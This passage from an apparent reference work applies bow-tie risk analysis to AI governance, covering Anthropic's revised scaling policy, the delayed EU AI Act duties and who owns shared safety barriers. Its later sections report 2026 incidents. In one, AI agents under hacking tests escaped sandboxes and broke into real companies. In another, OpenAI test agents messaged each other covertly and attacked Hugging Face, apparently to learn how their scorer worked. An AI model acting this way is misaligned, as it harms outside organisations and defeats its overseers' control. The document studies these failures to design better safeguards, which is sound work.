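| Detect: information | Tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold | Share of threshold decisions that rest mainly on staff judgement | Treat an unclear result as a crossing |
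| Detect: time | Testers finish late while training continues | Days between a test's due date and its completion | Training stops automatically when a test is overdue |
| Detect: conflicting interests | Staff who report a crossing cause a costly pause for their employer | Cases where a reviewer disagreed with the final assessment | An outside body makes the assessment |
| Decide: authority | Management rewrites the rule before it applies | Revisions that loosen a requirement, and days of notice given | New wording does not apply to models already in training |
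| Decide: motivation | A competitor is about to release a comparable model | Waivers, and uses of any clause about competitors | The board approves each waiver and publishes its reasons |
| Decide: conflicting interests | Decision-makers own shares that a pause would devalue | Number of decision-makers with such shares | Directors without shares can impose a pause |
| Act: competent staff | Too few specialists are available to build the missing safeguards, so pressure grows to end the pause early | Unfilled safety posts | Minimum staffing level |
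| Act: money | The company cannot afford the lost revenue | Months of costs that its cash would cover | Reserve set aside for a pause |

Anthropic's documents contain evidence of several of these factors. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 2.2 had a control for this problem, which required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

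Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but the policy sets no such condition for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's consent for every model above a certain capability level, and setting minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals. Both measures would burden the company less than a pause would.

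#### The company's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

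Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years. He also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite conclusion would have forced the company to stop, though he does not believe anyone made an unreasonable call.

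The 21 questions do not cover this pressure because they treat each function separately. The burden of acting can bias detection, so an analyst should also ask what burden each function places on the people who perform the other two. Dropping the commitment would relieve the pressure, but so would giving the assessment to people who do not bear that burden.

Many critics accept that the old commitment was unworkable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi prefers openly withdrawing a commitment to quietly breaking it, but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder to trust future promises from any developer. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that a developer has not committed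 to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of framework to change dramatically. In his essay, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The commenter is right about the classification. A commitment that the company can rewrite is only advice, like a release rule that managers can waive. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the change removed little protection and made the weakness easier to see.

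The argument about competition is harder to dismiss. A developer that pauses may give the lead to a careless rival, but shutting down the ammonia works would not cause a careless neighbour to store more ammonia. A pause can therefore be a sound barrier on one developer's diagram without making the industry as a whole safer. A rule that binds every developer would solve this, and Anthropic says that outside governance of all developers would probably be best.

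### Company pauses later in 2026

Within months, companies were pausing anyway. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks.

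Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if not satisfied. Anthropic said no known or suspected incident had prompted the decision. It had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment (making a system behave as people intend), and planned to move more than 100 others.

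Reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new models, whereas KTVU and the Associated Press, which it cites, describe a delay in training. An analyst would need to settle this before drawing the diagram, because a pause in releases would come too late for the three threats in the running example.

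The pauses are good evidence that developers can stop. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks without a legal order and used the time to move people into the work a pause is for. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky, who wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He could answer that six weeks is not significant, or that Anthropic acted on its own judgement and not because its policy required it.

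The pauses are much weaker evidence about the commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026). The pauses show willingness on particular dates, whereas the old commitment was meant to make holding back a requirement. Anthropic's management chose when to start the delay and will judge when to end it, and Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

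The decision was also made under little competitive or financial pressure. OpenAI had halted its own release two months earlier, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement. The case therefore shows that the barrier can work, but not whether it would hold under greater pressure.

In April, thezvi promised to admit a mistake in public if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. thezvi's response to the new essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes not. That fairly describes a discretionary measure, but it is a poor basis for estimating the probability of failure. Better evidence may come soon, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy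 framework on the speed of AI research. The framework would help to restore a barrier if it specified who must stop and which measurement triggers that obligation.

### The EU's postponed duties

A public barrier can also be missing because lawmakers have postponed it. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and the control of electricity supplies, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

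For example, a supplier might sell an electricity company an unsafe AI control system. The barrier would be a national authority that finds the breach, decides on an order and makes the supplier fix or withdraw the product. The answer for "decide: legal authority" is that the authority cannot enforce the relevant duties until they begin in December 2027. Other laws on product safety or electricity networks may still apply, but they would be separate barriers.

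The postponement is therefore not a degradation factor. A barrier is weakened if it has been in force and now works less well. If its owner has ended it, as Anthropic did with its general commitment to pause, it is withdrawn. If it has never been in force, it is not yet in place, and its probability of failure on demand is 1 until the start date. An analyst can draw such a barrier with a dashed outline and write the start date beside it.

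The distinction matters because training inspectors can repair a weakened barrier but cannot bring a missing one into force. It also shows the effect of a delay. Suppose, using invented rates, that three unsafe systems of this kind reach the market each year and the authority would have stopped half of them. Over the 16 months of the first postponement, four would reach the market, including two that the authority would have stopped.

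An earlier start might have achieved less than that. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited late technical standards and member states that had not yet appointed their authorities. A barrier that began in August 2026 would have been in place but badly degraded. Whether the extra time strengthens the barrier depends on how governments use it. The procedure can identify what to watch before the duties begin.

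| Function and need | Degradation factor | Indicator | Possible degradation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: information | No agreed standard exists for judging a system | Standards published, compared with the number planned | Interim guidance from the Commission |
| Detect: competent staff | The authority cannot recruit engineers | Unfilled posts | Experts shared between countries |
| Decide: time | Complaints wait too long | Days from report to decision | A deadline after which a senior official must decide |
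| Decide: conflicting interests | A government wants to protect a national supplier | Cases where managers overrule inspectors | Review by another country's authority |
| Act: motivation | Suppliers expect another delay and put off the work | New proposals to move the date | Staged deadlines, with progress published at each |

The postponement can still be a degradation factor for another barrier. A supplier that had hired safety reviewers for August 2026 might move them to other work, which would weaken the supplier's own barrier if those reviewers were already stopping unsafe products.

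### Choosing indicators

An indicator should change before the barrier fails, and someone outside the team that operates the barrier should be able to check it. Publication dates are easy to check from outside. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording and target date of each former goal. For example, the company aimed to be at least as good by 1 January 2027 at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported reaching this goal on 6 October 2026. Because the old wording stays online, readers can see whether the company met a goal or changed it.

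The number of missed deadlines is a less reliable sign of a weakening barrier when the operator can move the deadline. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The extension may have been sensible, but afterwards a count of missed deadlines would show no delay even if the company tested half as often. An analyst should therefore record the interval between evaluations as well as the number of missed deadlines.

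Counting revisions has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between version 3.0 and 8 July. One of these, version 3.2, strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Because a count would treat this the same as a revision that weakened oversight, someone has to read each change and note whether it tightens or loosens a requirement.

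Each indicator also needs a limit, set in advance, at which the board intervenes, such as more than one safety post in ten being empty for three months. If the board only tracks vacancies, they can rise for years without anyone having to respond.

### Where to stop

Degradation controls can weaken too. A minimum staffing level helps only if somebody counts the posts honestly, so the developer hires an auditor. The auditor may lack access or want its contract renewed, so somebody has to check the auditor, and this chain of checks has no natural end. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and the same questions about access and independence would apply to that review.

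Each further level of control can recover only what the level below it loses, so the benefit usually shrinks quickly. Suppose a factor would disable a barrier on 20 per cent of the occasions when it is needed. A control against that factor works 90 per cent of the time and, when working, catches the problem 80 per cent of the time. The factor then disables the barrier on 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 5.6 per cent of occasions. A second-level control that keeps the first one working 98 per cent of the time reduces this to about 4.3 per cent. Even a perfect third level could reduce it only to 4 per cent, and few estimates in AI governance are accurate enough for that difference to matter.

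Some practical rules follow.

- Draw one level of controls on the main diagram. Give a second level its own diagram only if the barrier is critical.
- Stop when the next control would support every barrier equally, as a competent board does, and record it once in a note.
- Stop when outsiders would notice the failure without help. Anyone can see that a company has not published a report on time.
- Stop when a perfect control at the next level would change the result by less than the uncertainty in the estimate.
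- Do not count a new level if the same person runs it and the level below. A chief executive who makes the decision and also chooses the auditor has added very little.

For a critical pause rule, the main diagram would show the outside body that assesses the model. A second diagram would show what keeps that body independent, such as Anthropic's ban on reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Checks on whether reviewers declare their interests truthfully would need a third diagram, which most teams can omit.

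## Who owns a barrier that several institutions operate?

A barrier that several institutions operate needs one owner who is accountable for all of it. Without one, the barrier can fail even if the legislature passes a sound law, the agency enforces it, the company follows its procedures and the auditor checks the records, because nobody has to make sure that the parts work together.

### What ownership means in a plant

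In a chemical plant, the owner of a barrier is a named post whose holder must keep the barrier to a performance standard and report any impairment. The instrument engineer might own the automatic trip on the ammonia vessel, and the engineer's successor would take it over with the job. The standard might require the inlet valve to close within ten seconds once the vessel is 85 per cent full, in at least 99 out of 100 tests. If the trip is out of order, the engineer must tell the plant manager, who stops the filling or has someone watch the gauge until the trip works again.

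The duty to report matters because people keep relying on a barrier until they hear that it is broken, as happened with the overfill switch at Buncefield.

The owner does not have to do all the work. An electrician may repair the trip and a colleague may inspect it, but they all answer to the plant manager, who can settle a disagreement the same day.

Institutions that operate a barrier together rarely have a common manager. Suppose a legislature requires "adequate isolation" of dangerous tests from the internet, an agency enforces the rule, a developer carries it out and an auditor checks once a year. The legislature never sees a test, and the agency does not know which tests are running at a given time. The developer knows, but it may interpret "adequate isolation" more loosely than the agency does. If the auditor finds an open connection and tells only the developer, the agency will still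 believe that the barrier works.

### A precedent from marine policy

Marine policy has the same difficulty, because many authorities manage the same water. *Putting on a bow-tie to sort out who does what and why* (Cormier, Elliott and Rice, 2018) is the closest worked precedent for placing institutions on a bow tie. In its bow tie, the threats are the pressures that human activities put on the sea, such as nutrients that run off farmland. The top event is a change in the ecosystem beyond a tolerable level, such as a toxic algal bloom. The consequences are losses to people, who may no longer be able to fish or swim there.

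#### Operators on the line, laws beside it

Cormier and colleagues separate the measures that control an activity from the arrangements that require those measures. They call the measures "operational controls". These are the specifications, procedures and tasks that govern an industry's daily work, such as the discharge limits in a pollution permit. They appear on the main lines of the diagram, and the industry carries them out to prevent the change, mitigate it or help the ecosystem recover.

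"Management controls" are the processes by which authorities set objectives and coordinate the operational controls. They include national laws, public authorities and international agreements, and Cormier and colleagues put them on the side branches. CCPS and EI would call them degradation controls, a category that also includes most AI laws. Cormier and colleagues treat water-quality monitoring similarly, because it shows managers whether they need to act but does not itself manage anyone's activities.

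Their main lines include procedures, which the CCPS and EI rules do not allow. Works also differ on where they place regulation. Cormier (2019), in *Marine Environmental Risk Assessment and Management*, assigns prevention to regulatory frameworks, and mitigation and recovery to conservation measures, which seems to move regulation back onto the main line. The two versions agree only if "framework" means the permits and standards that operators apply, and not the law behind them.

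The side branches also include pressures from outside the area a manager controls. For example, rising seas can undermine a town's defences against erosion. The town can strengthen the defences but cannot control the climate, so governments acting together are responsible for the cause, while the town deals with the effects.

#### The dredging company

Cormier and colleagues sort the people involved into six roles. Regulators license and control activities, Extractors take something out of the sea, and Inputters put something in. Affectees suffer from the effects, Beneficiaries gain from the use of the sea, and Influencers, such as campaigners and researchers, try to change what the others do. One person can have several roles, and fishermen can have all six.

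In one example, a company that dredges gravel from the seabed is an Extractor of gravel and an Inputter of the silt it stirs up. Regulators set conditions in its licence, which the company meets with measures such as silt curtains around the site, so that the silt does not smother animals on the seabed. The company also has to limit how much gravel it removes, because the gravel is a habitat and digging through to the clay below would release more silt. Fishermen are Affectees if the silt damages spawning grounds. Shipping companies benefit from safer channels, and builders from cheaper material. Influencers may lobby for stricter conditions, or for looser ones, arguing that quarrying on land could do more damage.

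In the example, the regulator sets the standard for the curtain, the company operates it, and the fishermen lose if it fails. The example does not show who checks that the curtain is in place, because none of the six roles is defined by checking. The regulator presumably checks, but an analyst looking for an owner would need that in writing.

#### What the exercise revealed

Cormier and colleagues mainly claim that the diagram identifies the measures needed for an objective and the agencies with full or partial authority over them. They also claim that it helps people avoid leaving out causes and consequences. Their most useful finding for AI is that one authority rarely controls all the preventive measures its objective depends on, even where a single regulator, such as England's Marine Management Organisation, has authority to maintain the state of the ecosystem. In Canada, the federal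 government protects marine waters, while provinces and territories manage activities on land that pollute them.

Canadian water rules from the early 1990s, for example, limited toxic effects on fish close to each activity but did not cover the nutrients that reached estuaries from the whole surrounding area. As activities grew in number and scale, the rules could not prevent their combined effect from making the water worse, even if every operator met its own standard.

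Cormier and colleagues report no comparison between planners who used the diagram and planners who did not, and no case in which an authority closed a gap and the sea recovered. The observation about divided authority also draws on earlier research, so a careful reader might have reached it without a bow tie. Their description of the method as "rigorous, transparent and defendable" is therefore a reasoned but untested claim about its design. They criticise managers for failing to assess whether measures work, and the same criticism applies to their own method until someone measures what the diagrams achieve.

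### An ownership table for two barriers

The marine roles can be adapted into five entries for each barrier: who sets the standard, who operates the barrier, who verifies it, who can order a stop, and who pays if it fails. The table fills in these entries for two barriers in the running example.

One barrier guards against threat 3, the accidental connection of a test environment to real systems. Before each test, software checks for any route to the internet and blocks the run if it finds one. In this version of the example, the developer has hired a testing company to host the environment. The other barrier acts against copies that persist on outside computers by having cloud companies close the accounts in which the copies run. The entries are invented but plausible.

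| Entry | Isolation check before a test | Closure of cloud accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Developer, in its contract with the testing company | Each cloud company, in its terms of use |
| Operates | Testing company's engineers | Each cloud company's security team |
| Verifies | No one | Each cloud company, for its own accounts |
| Can order a stop | Developer can withdraw the model; testing company can shut the environment | Each cloud company on its own servers; each government within its borders |
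| Pays if it fails | Organisations that the model breaks into | People and organisations that the copies harm |

No one is responsible for verifying the isolation check. The developer assumes that the testing company has checked its own network, and the testing company assumes that the developer would have complained about anything unsuitable. If each checked independently and caught nine out of ten open connections, only one in 100 would get past both, but if each leaves the work to the other, all of them get through. Naming a verifier who does not report to the engineers running the check would fix this.

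Several companies share the job of closing the cloud accounts, and no one can decide for all of them. Each company can close its own accounts within hours, but copies that remain at one company can spread again. Someone must have the authority to call for closure everywhere at once, and the companies must agree in advance to comply. Otherwise, the diagram shows one barrier where there are several partial ones.

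The developer and the testing company may both gain from a weak isolation check. Faster tests let the developer launch earlier and help the testing company satisfy its customer, while an outsider bears the damage. Suppose the check costs the developer €100,000 in delay, and skipping it creates a one in 200 chance of a break-in that does €40 million of damage. The expected damage is €200,000, so the check is worth having. But a developer that would pay less than half of the damage saves money by skipping the check. Making the developer liable for the full amount would remove this saving, if the victim could discover the break-in and prove where it came from.

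A mismatch between who is responsible for a risk and who is vulnerable to it is probably common. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assigned the main responsibility for AI risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

### Who owned the isolation of the 2026 tests?

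In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks before release, had built the tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, but the environment was connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests, separate from its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

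#### The developers' accounts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, blames the incidents on a misunderstanding. Anthropic wrote that its instructions told the models they had no internet access, and that neither it nor Irregular knew otherwise. Both companies could have checked the routes to the internet beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this promise about repairs does not settle who had been responsible before.

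In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that outside evaluations were the main thing its security work had missed. In the same post, however, it denied that its internal security contributed to the July incidents, arguing that they happened in someone else's environment. The denial is fair if "internal" means the company's own network, but a developer that sends out a model with reduced safeguards still has to ask where the model is going.

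On 9 September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. This affects ownership because Irregular could close the connection, but only Anthropic could train its models to behave differently. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

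Meta blamed the contractor more directly. It said a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had broken out of a closed environment.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model then stopped in all three cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, she adds that Google worked with its partner on "the changes they've now made to their testing processes". Google therefore helped with the changes but described the testing processes as its partner's.

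#### The contractor's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that someone had unintentionally made internet access available. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which someone had also mistakenly given the fictional target a name that matched a real web address. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The two counts may refer to different things, since one faulty set-up could affect several scenarios. But The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) relays a complaint from Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, that Irregular's wording made several break-ins sound like one.

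Irregular also explains that its job was difficult because customers usually want results in 48 to 72 hours and some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and normal activity in such a test also looks like an attack. These are good reasons why people reading logs would miss a break-in, but they do not explain why nobody found the open connection before the tests began, when there was far less to search. Irregular now plans to record each test's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with its customers, which suggests that the earlier process left room for misunderstanding.

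#### Who had to report the fault

The earliest known break-in was in January, but Anthropic did not discover the problem until 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and told Irregular on 27 July. During those four days, Irregular could not use Anthropic's findings to warn its other customers. In a plant, the barrier's owner would immediately have had a duty to report the impairment.

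The Brussels Times reports that Google detected the incidents in July, whereas Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of the month. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's warning led Google to search its records. According to Qazinform, Google also said it did not have to disclose the incidents publicly because the model's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. By that reasoning, a barrier's failure is reportable only if the next barrier fails too. A plant owner would report the first failure anyway, because the next barrier may not hold a second time.

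Outsiders also could not tell how far the problem reached. Martin (2026) asked Irregular on or before 7 August whether other customers were affected, and the company declined to say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case was not yet public. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* observes that the number of known incidents also depends on whether anybody looks back for them. Anthropic's search supports this, because the company missed the January incident at first and found it only while preparing records for an outside review.

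#### Developer, contractor or both

Irregular operated the isolation, since it built the environment. Neither its account nor Anthropic's mentions anyone who owned the barrier as a whole. The contracts may have named someone, but the word "misunderstanding" suggests that any such arrangement failed.

The developer seems to have the stronger case for owning the barrier, because it decides to remove the usual safeguards, knows most about the model and can withdraw it from any environment. The contractor also has a case, because it knows its own network and can switch off a faulty test for every customer. Each developer should therefore own the isolation of its own models, while the contractor operates it and has a duty to report any fault to all its customers at once. Joint ownership would recreate the arrangement in which each side relies on the other.

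Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to accept new conditions. They clarify several entries in the ownership table.

| Entry | During the tests | Under Anthropic's conditions from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Unclear: Anthropic expected no internet access, and Irregular's environment allowed it | Anthropic, which requires a sealed environment by default |
| Operates | Irregular | Outside evaluator |
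| Verifies | No one checked every route to the internet | Outside evaluator, partly by having the model try to escape under supervision |
| Can order a stop | Anthropic for its models; Irregular for its environment | Outside evaluator, whose monitor must alert a person and end a run that leaves its scope |
| Pays if it fails | Organisations that the models broke into | Not mentioned |

The standard is much better, but the evaluator now both operates the barrier and does most of the verifying. A rushed evaluator could skip the check and report a pass. Anthropic had promised in July more rigorous checks on its suppliers, which would help if Anthropic's own staff inspected the environment before the run.

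The entry for who pays remains the weakest. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says an ordinary cybersecurity company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulators. Anthropic and Irregular both describe helping the affected organisations, but neither mentions compensation. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, and victims cannot claim for damage they do not know about.

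### Risks that never reach the table

An ownership table shows which barriers lack an owner, but it leaves out any risk for which nobody has drawn a barrier. Maynard calls such neglected risks "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026). He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that affect which risks tend to remain when companies write their own frameworks: whether they can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much of a competitive disadvantage addressing it would create.

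Maynard's main example is persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe. In December 2023, OpenAI included it among four risks it would track and rate from low to critical. The company removed it in April 2025 because the framework now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through usage policies and misuse investigations, without published thresholds. In May 2026, much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, but the law had changed who chose the risks on the list.

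The example shows that public commitments on a risk can disappear without anyone denying that the risk exists. It is weaker evidence about what happened inside OpenAI, where staff may have worked on persuasion throughout. Maynard's paper builds on a draft by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and he rewrote that draft over three days. The model is an awkward source of help because Anthropic is one of the companies he compares, but anyone can check the published documents.

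Bow-tie rules can also leave threats without an owner. The rules require auditable barriers, so a team may omit a threat when it can't find one, as we would expect from Maynard's auditability filter. A team can avoid this by keeping every credible threat on the diagram, even if it has no barrier yet, and assigning someone to look for one.

The isolation of outside tests may have been neglected because a break-in at one company is far less severe than the harms that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Anthropic's own explanation is that a test containing only fictional targets can appear to carry little risk. The measurement and audit filters do not explain the neglect, because engineers can easily measure and audit an internet connection.

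### Accountability without power

A sceptic could object that naming an owner only decides in advance whom to blame. Suppose a developer names its head of testing as owner of the isolation check. The night before a test, she finds an open connection, but only the chief executive can postpone the run, and he does not answer. The test goes ahead and the model breaks into another company's systems. Naming her as owner did not prevent this, and it may even have made matters worse if her colleagues stopped checking because isolation was now her job.

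The objection is right about owners who cannot act, such as marine authorities that are responsible for an ecosystem but cannot control the industries that damage it. Cormier and colleagues describe a United Nations debate over whether to put all of those industries under one environmental authority. They report that nobody had yet proposed a way to do this that would still let sectoral regulators pursue their social and economic aims.

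Within one company, the barrier's owner should be able to stop the activity alone, but restarting it should require a second person's agreement. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the day it found the problem, so somebody there had the power to stop them. A developer can extend this power to a contractor by giving a named person at each company the right to end a run. The developer should also protect owners who report faults promptly, since people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

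Verifiers also need power, at least over what they publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but this arrangement relied on Anthropic choosing not to use its power.

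METR has since gained much wider access. For its investigation of the break-ins, it can see confidential records and talk to employees for an initial eight weeks. In October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same kind of access as its own staff. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes this but argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He worries that they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

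No contract connects every cloud company and government that might have to remove copies of an escaped AI system. Until they agree to follow a coordinator, the analyst should write "no one" in the entry for who can order a stop, because naming a coordinator they could all ignore would hide the lack of an agreement.

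## What does a diagram of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show?

The bow tie below is this reference's own reconstruction, not OpenAI's or Hugging Face's. It shows that OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave before they attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped the tests. It also shows that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, operated most of the barriers that limited the harm.

Three documents supply most of the entries. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's tests, alerts and repairs, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and why.

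The joint report is only a partial check on OpenAI's account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. However, OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact non-public information, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The entries about OpenAI's barriers therefore rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader called for the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has after a crash.

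### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a given weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents without its usual safeguards, because those would have hidden the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

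The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet. They also found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

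| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decide not to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocks out the shared service; OpenAI finds that they have compromised it and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
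| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its platform. The company says the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym tasks, stored in five datasets, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*.

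Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues think their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Wijk and colleagues' joint report is more convincing because they could read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions.

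### Choosing the top event

The event at the centre of the diagram should come before the attack itself. The agents had been on the internet for three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Those three days belong on the right of the diagram because OpenAI could still have limited the harm during them.

A better top event is "Agents under test act on the internet without authorisation, and OpenAI does not stop them within 24 hours". This changes the running example's top event by giving a number of hours and replacing "cannot stop" with "does not stop". OpenAI could probably have ended the tests at any time if it had known what was happening. Logs also record only what a company did, so they could not show that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents.

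The first access after the rebuild came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so a 24-hour limit puts the top event at 00:06 on 9 July. The choice of 24 hours is arbitrary but makes little difference. OpenAI began stopping the tests more than 11 days after that first access, so control would also count as lost under a limit of one hour or one week. Any limit of up to three days puts the top event before the attack.

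By the same definition, OpenAI probably first lost control in late May. Its report describes unauthorised internet access on 26 May and again in June, and mentions no effective response until July. The diagram covers the second loss of control, which followed the restart on 7 July, and treats everything OpenAI did before then as an attempt at prevention.

Three consequences belong on the right of the diagram. The agents could break into an outside organisation, take over OpenAI's own research systems, or alter models and software that Hugging Face's users download. The first happened, and the second partly happened on 19 July. Hugging Face found no sign of the third.

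### The left side: a warning that nobody had to act on

The threat is that agents unable to solve their tasks try to break out of the test environment. None of the three threats in the running example describes this well. Nobody stole the model's weights or connected the environment to the internet by mistake, although that mistake did happen in other tests that year. The closest is the use of a model after testing has missed its dangerous behaviour, but here the behaviour appeared during a test designed to measure danger. A developer that runs such tests should add breakout attempts to its diagram as a fourth threat.

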